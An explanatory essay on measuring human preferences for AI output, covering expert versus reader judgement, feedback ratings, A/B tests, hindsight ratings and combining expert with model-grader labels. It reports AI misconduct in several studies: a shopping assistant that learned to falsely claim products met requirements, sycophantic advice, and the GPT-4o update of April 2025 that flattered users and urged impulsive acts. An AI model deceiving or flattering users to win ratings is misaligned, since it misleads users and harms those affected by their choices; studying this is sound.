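In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?" According to *Problems with AI prose*, an online essay about the quiz, readers compared five pairs of passages, each with one by a well-known writer and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after seeing the human version. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54% preferred the AI text. They treat this result as independent support for their own findings.

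The quiz, however, asked about taste. Its introduction, which Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer* reproduces, told readers to choose "the sample you like better". The experiment with 50 authors asked which text was better written and told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. The two questions can get different answers, since a person can like a thriller more than a novel she thinks is better written.

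With 86,000 people, random error in the average is well under half a percentage point. The bigger uncertainty comes from having only five pairs. If the AI's share of the vote typically varies by ten points from one pair to another, using the five-pair average to estimate its share on other passages has a margin of error of about nine points, which adding more readers would not reduce.

The choice of passages may also have favoured the AI. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post by someone who took the quiz, points out that Claude had selected the human passages, that not all of them were especially good, and that many readers would recognise one of them at once. FlowingData, a website about statistics and data graphics, says that short, isolated passages don't test whether a writer can stay coherent, and that longer ones would probably favour people.

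Readers split 50% to 50% on the passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. Perhaps most had no strong opinion, or perhaps half loved McCarthy's prose and half disliked it. An editor would treat those cases very differently, but a quiz that records one choice per pair can't distinguish them.

### Whose judgement should count?

Experts and readers disagree mainly about craft, and about how much it should matter when readers don't ask for it. Few people think that readers can settle facts by voting, or that critics can decide what somebody else enjoys.

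The first argument for experts is that they notice things ordinary readers miss. *Art or Artifice?* uses the Consensual Assessment Technique from creativity research, which holds that the most valid judgement of a creative work is the collective judgement of experts in its field. Its experts agreed moderately on individual tests (kappa 0.41) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69). The experiment with 50 authors supports the argument more directly. When readers had the original beside them, trained readers mostly rejected the prompted models' imitations, while general readers were split evenly. With fine-tuned models, both groups usually chose the AI text. The two groups seem to differ more in what they notice than in what they like, although no independent measure shows that the trained readers were right.

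Experts may agree with each other because they learned the same habits. One writer told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that American writing programmes make writers sound alike, much as AI does. Noticing more faults also doesn't settle how much each one should matter. An editor who has seen a metaphor a hundred times finds it stale, while a reader seeing it for the first time may find it striking, and both are reporting their experience accurately.

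Experts may also be better at recognising work that will last. People can enjoy a smooth passage on a first reading and remember nothing from it, while a more difficult one may reward rereading. But this argument still makes readers the standard, since it relies on experts to predict what later readers will value. None of these studies tested whether experts can do that.

Editors and agents decide which books reach the shops, and several of the trained readers have since won major fellowships or become editors at literary magazines. An author who wants to know whether a magazine will accept a story should therefore ask people like them. Their power over publication is a good reason to predict their judgement, but it doesn't make their taste better. Self-published authors can also reach readers without an editor's approval.

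The case for readers is simpler, because stories exist for the people who read them. A comedy that amuses only comedians has failed most of its audience. *Art or Artifice?* acknowledges that non-experts can be competent judges of imaginative writing, although it used experts. Readers also lose their own money and time when they choose badly.

However, a reader's first choice between two short passages may not reflect everything the reader wants. Some people read critics because they want help finding books they wouldn't have chosen alone. The choice of readers also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their general readers broadly representative of people who buy books, but selected them by education, country of birth and approval record. Some of them may never read literary fiction, and their opinion of an imitation of Rachel Cusk, a novelist with a demanding style, is weak evidence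 of what Cusk's audience wants.

Ordinary readers' preferences deserve the most weight when the work exists to be enjoyed and readers can see what is wrong with it, but experts' preferences deserve more weight when the fault is hidden or will harm someone other than the reader.

### Four hard cases

Averaging reader and expert scores, a common way to combine them, can rank a popular but false health article above an accurate one. Suppose readers give the false article 9 out of 10 and doctors give it 2, while the accurate article gets 5 from readers and 9 from doctors. If readers get 70% of the weight, the false article scores 6.9 and the accurate one 6.2. Popularity ought to count against the false article, because more people will follow its bad advice. Doctors should first decide which articles are accurate enough to publish. Readers should then choose among those, because an accurate article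 doesn't help if nobody finishes it.

A children's story has several audiences. The child hears it, a parent pays for it and may have to read it aloud many times, and a teacher may use it in class. Only the child can show whether it is fun. An adult who knows about child safety should check the plot, because a six-year-old may not notice that a game of hide-and-seek in an old refrigerator could be fatal. Training may even mislead an expert who is judging the writing. Trained readers dislike clichés because they have seen them so often, but "as quiet as a mouse" may be new to a six-year-old. The right expert is someone who knows how children respond to stories, which a prize-winning novelist may not know.

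Advertising is an exception to the rule that a work is for its readers, because a company pays for an advertisement to get people to buy something. Creative directors may admire an advertisement that sells nothing, and viewers may find one irritating and still buy the product. If the company can measure sales, they are a better target than either group's approval. But a false claim may sell very well, so someone who knows the product and the law has to check the claims before anyone measures sales.

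The intended reader of a legal brief is an expert, the judge who decides the case, so an evaluator should ask whether a judge would find the brief clear and persuasive. The client pays for the brief but may prefer an angry one that annoys the court. Another lawyer can check the brief's correctness, including whether the cited cases exist and support the argument, but can only estimate how persuasive a judge would find it. To assess persuasiveness, a few retired judges would probably be a better panel than a larger number of practising lawyers.

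## How to tell what an audience really prefers

Evaluators have to decide how to measure preference as well as whose preference counts, because one person can hold conflicting preferences about the same answer. Suppose Dana wants to open a café and asks a chatbot about her business plan. One answer praises the plan, and another warns that the rent would take half of her income. In a survey, Dana says she wants honest criticism from a chatbot. But when she sees the two answers, she picks the praise, feels encouraged and signs a lease. A year later the café has closed, and she wishes she had read the warning more carefully.

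A stated preference is what people say they prefer, and Dana says she prefers criticism. A revealed preference is what their choices show, and Dana chose praise. A considered preference is what people prefer after time, use or information, and Dana ends up preferring the warning. Even her stated preference depends on when she is asked. If the chatbot had asked for a rating just after praising her plan, she would probably have given it five stars.

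None of these is automatically her real preference. People may tell a survey what sounds sensible, and they may choose in a hurry. Considered preferences depend partly on luck, since Dana would have been grateful for the same careless praise if the café had succeeded. An evaluator needs to ask many people so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. The delay also matters more for some products. A joke succeeds if it makes somebody laugh, even if they forget it by the evening, but advice about a lease still has to be good a year later.

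### Five ways to measure a preference

| Method | What it observes | Who is missing | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters judge for others | Stated preferences about finished output | The people who will use the output | Raters guess at other people's needs and lose nothing if they are wrong |
| A user study with the intended audience | Statements and choices during a set task | People who decline or have no time | The researcher chose the task, and people know that somebody is watching |
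| Ratings inside a product | Stated preferences during real use | Nearly everyone who doesn't click, and people who have left | Strong feelings prompt ratings, and the button's meaning may be unclear |
| A randomised comparison of live versions | Revealed preferences, such as returning or buying | People who don't use the product yet | Novelty, habit and a short test |
| A later follow-up | Considered preferences | People who drop out | Luck, poor memory and outcomes that people never discover |

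Collecting ratings inside a product is almost free, while a follow-up study is expensive because researchers have to keep track of people for weeks or months. But if a cheap method measures the wrong preference, collecting more data won't correct the error.

### What users notice and outside raters miss

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested how using a model differs from judging its output. They collected 1,015 sessions in which crowd workers used one of four language models, all now obsolete, for tasks such as solving crosswords and summarising news.

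In the summary task, 39 workers edited the models' drafts to make them accurate, relevant and coherent. Other workers, who had done no editing, then judged a sample of the original drafts. Two of the models, both versions of GPT-3, came out in opposite orders:

| Model | Helpfulness, rated by editors (1 to 5) | Size of the edits (words) | Drafts that outside raters found consistent with the article |
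|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.20 | 12.4 | 65% |
| TextBabbage | 3.40 | 16.3 | 89% |

TextBabbage copied long stretches of the articles, which kept its drafts faithful to the source but left more work for the editors. The outside raters noticed the faithfulness. Both groups gave sensible answers, but to different questions. The editors' answer matters more to a newspaper that wants to save its editors' time, and the outside raters' answer matters more to one that publishes drafts unedited.

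Users' judgement has limits too. In the crossword task, 350 workers each had help from one of the models. They rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the others on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one and did worse than users of other models on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that users found fluent answers helpful even when they were wrong. Users can report reliably on whether they felt helped, but someone has to check their answers to find out whether the help worked.

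Hiring people to use a product brings an evaluation closer to real use, but it doesn't give them the audience's reasons for using it. One crossword player said the task might be less fun if the AI gave all the answers. Someone who solves crosswords for pleasure could prefer a model that gives hints, while a paid worker with 30 minutes to fill may just want the solution.

The judging method also matters in a user study. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked people to judge the same eight texts by four models, using a different numerical method for each group. GPT-4 came first with every method, but the order of the other three models changed. With only five people per method, chance may explain some of the changes. The people who compared all 28 possible pairs of texts needed 61 minutes on average, compared with 26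 for those who rated texts one at a time, and three of the five found it tedious. Some participants started skimming. Although a single comparison is easy, the results of such a long series can depend on people's patience as much as on their preferences.

### Ratings inside a product are sparse and selective

Few people press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though the buttons seem to avoid these problems because real users rate answers to their own requests. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of the answers (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations. At that rate, collecting 800 ratings would take more than 130,000 messages.

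People give feedback far more often when they have agreed to do so. In a planned trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, or 86%. The true response rate may have been higher, since one form could cover several conversations. A small group of committed users can therefore give feedback on nearly all their conversations, though people who join such a trial may be unusually patient with the software.

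The bigger problem with voluntary ratings is who chooses to give them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) studies this with a simulation in which about 62.5% of answers are good. Users are more likely to rate some topics than others, and dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The effect on a simple average is easy to calculate. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate an answer, the share of positive ratings is

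0.625 / (0.625 + 3 × 0.375) = 36%

When dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, a product that satisfies most of its users can appear to disappoint most of them. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to respond, the positive share of ratings falls to 14%. Collecting more ratings makes the figures more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

This bias can reverse the order of two models, but only if it affects them unequally. Suppose model A satisfies 70% of its users and model B 60%. People use A mostly for coding, where dissatisfied users are five times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, and B mostly for letters, where they are twice as likely. A's ratings are then 32% positive and B's 43%, so the worse model appears better. A developer can avoid this by assigning users to the models at random, or by asking a random sample of users for ratings instead of waiting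 for volunteers.

Users also disagree about what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 32 had a way to give feedback. Nearly all of the 32 asked for negative feedback, but many asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. The researchers, who worked with eBay, also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Some users thought the thumbs rated the text on the screen, and others thought the thumbs rated the whole feature. When the researchers described a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some users ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. The study was small and these problems were imagined, but it suggests that a count of thumbs-down may leave out the worst failures.

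Users' follow-up messages can also serve as feedback. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the developers' messages. It labeled about 7% negative and 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. Its labels matched the researchers' own reading 75% of the time. Developers whose messages were more positive were slightly more likely to keep using the assistant, but the correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for only about 2% of the variation in continued use.

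In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted any request to fix or add something, such as a label on the axis of a graph, as feedback. By that definition, more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, mostly negative. But a person who asks for a labelled axis may be pleased with the graph and only want to improve it further.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests before positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some Chatbot Arena users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. Rewarding whatever earns praise would teach a model to go along with such requests more often. Training on the content of complaints improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

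### Live comparisons can reverse with time

In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to one of two live versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, the developer can attribute a large enough difference in behaviour to the versions themselves. The test also covers everyone who uses the product, including people who never press a feedback button.

What users do in the first weeks may not predict what they do later. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from social media and video platforms, which have run such tests for much longer than AI companies. They report that platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Two longer experiments show the risk:

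| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook filtered less clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users | After one month, they saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active than other users |
| YouTube showed fewer videos it considered trashy | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the comparison group's |

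In both cases, deciding on the early result would have favoured the version that did worse in the long run. The figures come from internal documents and company statements, so outsiders can't easily check them, and results from a video feed may not apply to chatbots. But chatbots face the same problem if people enjoy flattery at first and later stop trusting it.

Even a long test may not show whether people return to a product because they like it, because their employer pays for it, or because moving their files elsewhere is a nuisance. Some platforms therefore ask a random sample of users survey questions, such as whether a post was worth their time. Random sampling corrects for the few very active people who produce most of the clicks, but not for people who ignore the question. Some platforms also train models to predict how everyone else would answer, but one platform reported a typical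 correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and real answers.

### Asking again after people know the outcome

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out. A model can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Hindsight feedback, which users give after they know the outcome, removes the second option.

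In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants. They trained one version of a small model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, with a language model playing the customer for both. They then recruited 200 people to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the assistant. They decided whether to buy, rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

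| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, but more than a full point apart afterwards. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

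When people were asked mattered much more here than how many were asked. With about 100 people per assistant, the first difference, 0.05 points, could easily be chance. If it were real, an evaluator would need about 6,200 people per assistant to detect it reliably, and would then confidently choose the assistant that misled its customers. Detecting the later difference would take about 25 people per assistant.

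The participants spent imaginary money, and both models are obsolete. The outcome was also unusually clear, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Career or marriage advice may take years to prove good or bad, and most people will never know what would have happened if they had ignored it.

Flattery can also harm people who don't rate the advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. People who received flattering advice rated its quality higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Their willingness to repair the conflict was also lower, by 28% after a hypothetical chat and 10% after a live one. The other person in the conflict may therefore have missed out on an apology, which the user's ratings don't capture. Because people only said they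 were likely to return, the experiments don't show how many would have done so.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from more than 500,000 real, user-rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A program flagged conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or leading them to make judgements or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

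Ratings fell below average only when users recognised what had gone wrong. Some users had sent a personal message that Claude wrote for them and later told it that the message "wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm were rated much lower than average. But where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, and most of these users still held the belief. They would report being satisfied in a follow-up survey. To learn their considered preference, a researcher would first have to give them the missing information.

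These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, though the result isn't flattering to the company. The severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a serious risk of false belief.

### Labels that say "made by AI"

An evaluator also has to decide whether to tell people that a machine produced the work. Hiding the source shows how people respond to the text alone. But real readers may see a label, which can change how much they like the text or whether they buy it. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians gave lower ratings to answers they knew came from an AI. This may be an example of a label's effect, but there were too few physicians to show how large the effect is.

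A better experiment shows each of two texts with each of two labels, and gives each reader only one combination. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Labelled "made by AI" | Labelled "written by a person" |
|---|---|---|
| AI story | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Human story | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Readers rate the AI story 0.2 points higher than the human one when both have the same label. The AI label lowers either story's rating by 0.6 points. If the publisher labels both honestly, the human story scores higher, 3.8 to 3.4, although readers would have preferred the AI story in a test without labels. Half of the readers in this experiment see a false label, so the researcher has to tell them the truth afterwards.

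A reader may give both stories a 4 and still refuse to pay for one written by a machine, perhaps to support human writers. The publisher can find out what readers will buy by offering the honestly labelled stories at a real price to randomly chosen groups. Labels may also matter less once people are used to them, so a result from one year may not hold in the next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

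On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began to withdraw the update the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the company's fixed tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the users, and later called this "the wrong call".

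None of the fixed tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, so they didn't detect it.

A better score in the live comparison was weak evidence that people were better off. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added those same ratings to the model's training, so the training was partly aimed at raising the score. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

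The expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, but none of them explicitly identified it as sycophancy. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style. This is also only one case, and although OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers have doubts about every update, their doubts are no reason to stop one. The argument for taking them seriously is that a delay to investigate usually does much less harm than a bad release.

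By the Sunday after the update's release, user feedback and OpenAI's internal signals had made it clear that the model was sycophantic. Wide use exposed the problem, perhaps because far more people were using the model in more situations, or perhaps because some of them had time to tire of the flattery. OpenAI published no figures, so we can't tell which. We also don't know whether most users came to regret the update, because OpenAI judged it partly by the company's own rules, which discourage sycophancy.

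OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some users try updates early, and block a release for problems with the model's behaviour even when live tests look good.

### Five questions about validity

An evaluation of preference is valid if it measures the preference that somebody needs to know about. Five questions can expose most failures:

1. Are these the right people? Kraus and Kroll argue that when users have to agree with a model's decisions, the evaluation data should represent those users.
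2. Are they doing the real task, for their own reasons and with the usual amount of time?
3. Are they comparing the output with realistic alternatives, including the option of not using AI?
4. Is somebody asking them at the right time, when they know enough to judge?
5. Does the score predict later behaviour that nobody used to build it?

OpenAI's live comparison does well on the first three questions because real users did their own tasks, and the alternative was the version they would otherwise have had. It does badly on the last two because it relied on short-term reactions and on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model.

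The publisher who wants to know whether 14-year-olds enjoy a model's stories can use the same questions to design a study. The readers should be 14-year-olds, including some who rarely read. They should read whole stories at home and be free to stop. They should compare the model's story with a human story that the publisher would otherwise print, with both labelled as they would be in the shop. Each reader should say which story was better when they finish reading, and again a month later.

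The publisher then has to decide how many readers to recruit. Suppose it wants to distinguish a 55% preference for the AI stories from an even split. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a preference when there is none, which is the usual significance level. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent choices it needs is

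n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Most people round the result up to 800. To detect a 52% preference, the publisher would need about 4,900 choices.

Choices are independent only if they come from different readers and different stories. If 800 teenagers all compare the same two stories, the result applies only to those two stories. Suppose readers agree about as little as the general readers in the study of 50 authors, with a kappa of 0.08. The publisher then needs at least 63 pairs of stories, however many readers it recruits. With 100 pairs and 20 readers for each, its 2,000 choices give as much information as about 790 independent ones. If reading two stories takes an hour and readers earn $15 an hour, the study costs $30,000, plus recruitment and the stories.

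A live comparison in which each reader gets only one story needs more people. To tell a 55% completion rate from a 50% one, the publisher would need about 1,560 readers for each version. To detect a rise in returning customers from 40% to 41%, it would need about 38,000 for each, and only a popular product has that many readers.

The follow-up a month later will lose some readers. If 60% of readers reply, the study loses little precision and can still detect a preference of about 55.5%. The greater risk is that the readers who don't reply differ from those who do. Suppose 60% of those who reply prefer the AI stories. If the missing readers are evenly split, the true figure is 56%, but if two thirds of them prefer the human stories, it is 49% and the preference disappears. The publisher should therefore pay readers to reply even if they disliked every story, and report how the result changes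 under different assumptions about the missing readers.

To test whether readers' stated preferences predict what they later choose, the publisher can wait a month and then offer every reader a choice between two free stories, one by the model and one by a person. If 65% of the readers who had preferred the AI story choose the model's story again, compared with 45% of the rest, the earlier score helps predict real behaviour. About 95 readers in each group would be enough to detect a difference of that size. If both groups choose the model's story equally often, the publisher has learned little from the earlier score about what readers will want to read next.

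## Combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones

An evaluator who can afford only a few expert labels can combine them with many cheap ones. A small set of expert labels gives an unbiased but imprecise score, while a large set from a crowd or a model grader gives a precise score that may be wrong by an unknown amount. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this trade-off for model graders, which also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. If experts judge a random sample of the outputs that already have cheap labels, the evaluator can measure how far off the cheap labels are and correct the score. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems instead treat a model's grades as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb.

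### The combined estimate

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of a chatbot's 10,000 answers its doctors would call correct.

1. A model grader judges all 10,000 answers and accepts 85% of them.
2. The hospital draws 400 of the answers at random, and doctors judge those without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. On the 400, the doctors accept 66% and the grader had accepted 84%, so the average difference, expert minus cheap, is −18 points.
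4. The hospital adds this difference to the grader's overall average: 85% − 18 = 67%.

The estimate is unbiased for the doctors' judgement. Averaged over all the random samples the hospital might have drawn, the difference in step 3 equals the difference across all 10,000 answers, so adding it to the grader's average cancels the grader's bias, however large. The method removes even errors that every cheap rater shares, which adding more cheap raters can't do.

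The same estimate can also be written as the doctors' average plus a small adjustment:

estimate = expert average on the sample + w × (cheap average on everything − cheap average on the sample)

With w = 1, this is 66% + (85% − 84%) = 67%, as before. The grader accepted slightly fewer answers in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average, so the formula raises the doctors' score a little. If the grader's verdicts have little to do with the doctors', this adjustment mostly adds noise and w should be close to zero. The best weight is the correlation between the two kinds of label, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations (expert over cheap). With that weight,

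variance = σ²(1 − r²) / n + r²σ² / N

Here σ² is the variance of a single expert label, n is the number of expert labels, N is the number of cheap labels (including those on the sample), and r is the correlation between expert and cheap labels. Adding cheap labels shrinks only the second term. With evenly split verdicts, r = 0.7 and 200 expert labels, the margin of error is 6.9 points without cheap labels, 5.2 points with 2,000 of them and 4.9 points with an unlimited number.

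With unlimited free cheap labels, the second term disappears and the evaluator needs only 1 − r² times as many expert labels. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of them (49%), and a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter. When cheap labels cost money, the evaluator has to balance the two kinds. With the best balance, the total cost relative to using experts alone is

relative cost = (√(1 − r²) + r × √(cheap price / expert price))²

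| Correlation (r) | Cheap labels are free | Cost 0.1% of an expert label | Cost 1% | Cost 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | saves 25% | saves 22% | saves 16% | costs 12% more |
| 0.7 | saves 49% | saves 46% | saves 39% | saves 3% |
| 0.9 | saves 81% | saves 78% | saves 72% | saves 38% |

The last column is the price of a $15-an-hour rater compared with a $100-an-hour expert who works equally fast. At that price, crowd labels are hardly worth adding to expert labels unless they match the experts very closely. Model graders suit this method better because they cost so little.

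### Agreement can overstate the saving

Researchers usually report how often a grader agrees with experts, but the number of expert labels it saves depends on how well its labels correlate with theirs. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them by chance. A grader can therefore agree with experts often and still have zero correlation with them, in which case its labels don't reduce the number of expert labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that zero correlation is possible at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

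When both raters split their verdicts evenly between two options, r is twice the agreement rate minus one. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human votes from LMArena. On a two-way choice, that would give a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%, though this is rough because the votes also include ties. By the same formula, GDPval's grader, at 66% agreement, would save about 10%.

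Noise in the expert labels is part of the problem. Even a grader that perfectly predicted the average expert's verdict on each output could not predict which individual expert would dissent. With one expert per output, r² therefore can't exceed the kappa between experts. GDPval's experts had a kappa of about 0.42, so a perfect grader would save at most 42% of their labels.

For questions of taste, the limit is usually much lower. The general readers who compared prompted models' passages with human ones had a kappa of 0.08. A program that predicted exactly what share of readers would prefer each passage would therefore save only 8% of the labels, if each reader judged a different pair.

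### A grader no better than the model it grades

Model graders are most appealing when a new model comes out and nobody has had time to judge it, but the new model may be better than the grader. Suppose a grader marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. If a better model gets everything right that the grader does, plus some questions the grader gets wrong, those extra correct answers are marked wrong, so the model's score falls as it improves. Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they marked the ten leading models of July 2024 against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, the ranking changed considerably.

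The combined estimate corrects the ranking if the expert sample is large enough, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many expert labels it can save. If the grader agrees with the expert label no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, r² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased method that samples at random can cut the number of expert labels by more than half, however many cheap labels it uses.

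For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader misjudges ten of the 100. In the best case, the grader catches all ten bad answers and wrongly flags ten good ones. Half of its flags are then false, r² is 0.44, and the hospital still needs 56% of the expert labels it would need without the grader. If the grader instead misses five bad answers and wrongly flags five good ones, r² falls to 0.20.

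Dorner and colleagues' experiments usually saved fewer labels than the limit allows. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by experts, using GPT-4's grades saved less than half of the labels for each of the six models. On MMLU, the savings exceeded half only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the savings somewhat, but not beyond the limit for models as good as the grader.

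These models are old, but the proof also applies to newer ones if the grader is no better at grading than the model is at the task. That condition can fail, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the most it can replace rises from half of the expert labels to three quarters. The proof also covers crowds, so if a model answers medical questions correctly more often than a crowd grades the answers correctly, the crowd's labels can replace at most half of the doctors' labels.

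### Choosing which outputs the experts see

When outputs are sampled at random, experts label many that the cheap rater has almost certainly judged correctly. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to send experts more of the doubtful outputs without biasing the result. The cheap rater labels every output. Each output then goes to an expert with a known probability, proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error and capped at 100%. If an output with a 10% chance of selection is chosen, the difference between its expert and cheap labels counts ten times, because it stands for about ten similar outputs. Every output must have some chance of selection, or the evaluator would never find the errors among those left out.

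Suppose the cheap rater is wrong on 1% of 800 easy answers and 25% of 200 hard ones. The square roots of these error rates are 0.1 and 0.5, so a hard answer should be five times as likely to go to an expert. A budget of 180 expert labels gives each easy answer a 10% chance of going to an expert and each hard answer a 50% chance. The margin of error for the average over the 1,000 answers is then about 2.2 points. If every answer had the same chance, the evaluator would need about 320 expert labels for the same margin.

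Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena's prompts. To reach a typical error of five points, it needed about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would have required, or about 50% on a subset with only the easiest and hardest comparisons. However, the "expensive" label was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict those verdicts. The test therefore shows that the method can work when one model imitates another, but not how much it would save on human experts. On the full set, choosing the doubtful comparisons for expensive labels was only slightly better than choosing at random at a well-set rate, so most of the saving came from having the cheap labels.

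The results with human labels were more modest. For Seahorse, a collection of summaries in several languages, the cheap rater was not very accurate, and the savings were small even when the researchers gave the method perfect knowledge of where the rater was wrong. The savings vanish when the cheap rater's average squared error is about as large as the variance of the expert's labels, because the selection rule then sends everything to the experts. If experts accept half of the outputs, this happens when the cheap rater is wrong on a quarter of them. Using the best weight w would still keep a small part of the saving if the cheap labels cost almost nothing.

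An evaluator starting on a new task doesn't know where the cheap rater will make mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried to learn this by sending the first 200 outputs to the expensive rater, and also tried reusing settings from earlier comparisons of other models. Reusing settings saved more, so the method is most attractive for a test that keeps adding new models.

Cheap raters do the most damage when they are confident and wrong. If a cheap rater is sure that a harmful answer is safe, that answer might have only a 1% chance of going to an expert. Most samples would miss the answer, and the few that included it would count it 100 times. Setting a minimum chance of perhaps 5% or 10% gives up some of the saving but makes the estimate much more stable.

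### Many cheap graders, and cheaper questions for people

The number of separate averages that people want is the main reason expert evaluation gets expensive. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, address this by using many model graders to learn how tasks and models resemble one another. Their method describes each model by its level on ten hidden skills, each prompt by how much it needs those skills, and each rater by how much weight the rater gives them:

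score = sum over the ten skills of (model's level × prompt's need × rater's weight)

The program first estimates the models' levels and the prompts' requirements from cheap grades alone. It then keeps those estimates fixed and uses the human labels only to learn the human weights. The human labels therefore need to be sufficient to estimate only about ten numbers, rather than a separate score for every model on every kind of task.

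With 10% of the human labels, the method could tell some models apart within individual categories. For BigGen Bench, a test of language models, 10% was about 278 labels spread over 695 prompts. On a test of image generators, the method found that Google's Imagen did significantly worse than a rival, SDXL, on one category of prompts, but found no significant difference between them on another.

This approach depends on stronger assumptions than the combined estimate. If ten skills don't capture what people care about, more human labels won't fully correct the result. In a simulation with 500 prompts and 500 human labels, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 85% to 92% of the time. A slower calculation fixed this by making the intervals about a fifth wider. Maia Polo and colleagues also found that the method fails when the graders are near-copies and measure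 something that people don't value. Adding graders with different criteria helps. The researchers advise against using the method where a program can check the output directly, as with code that has good tests.

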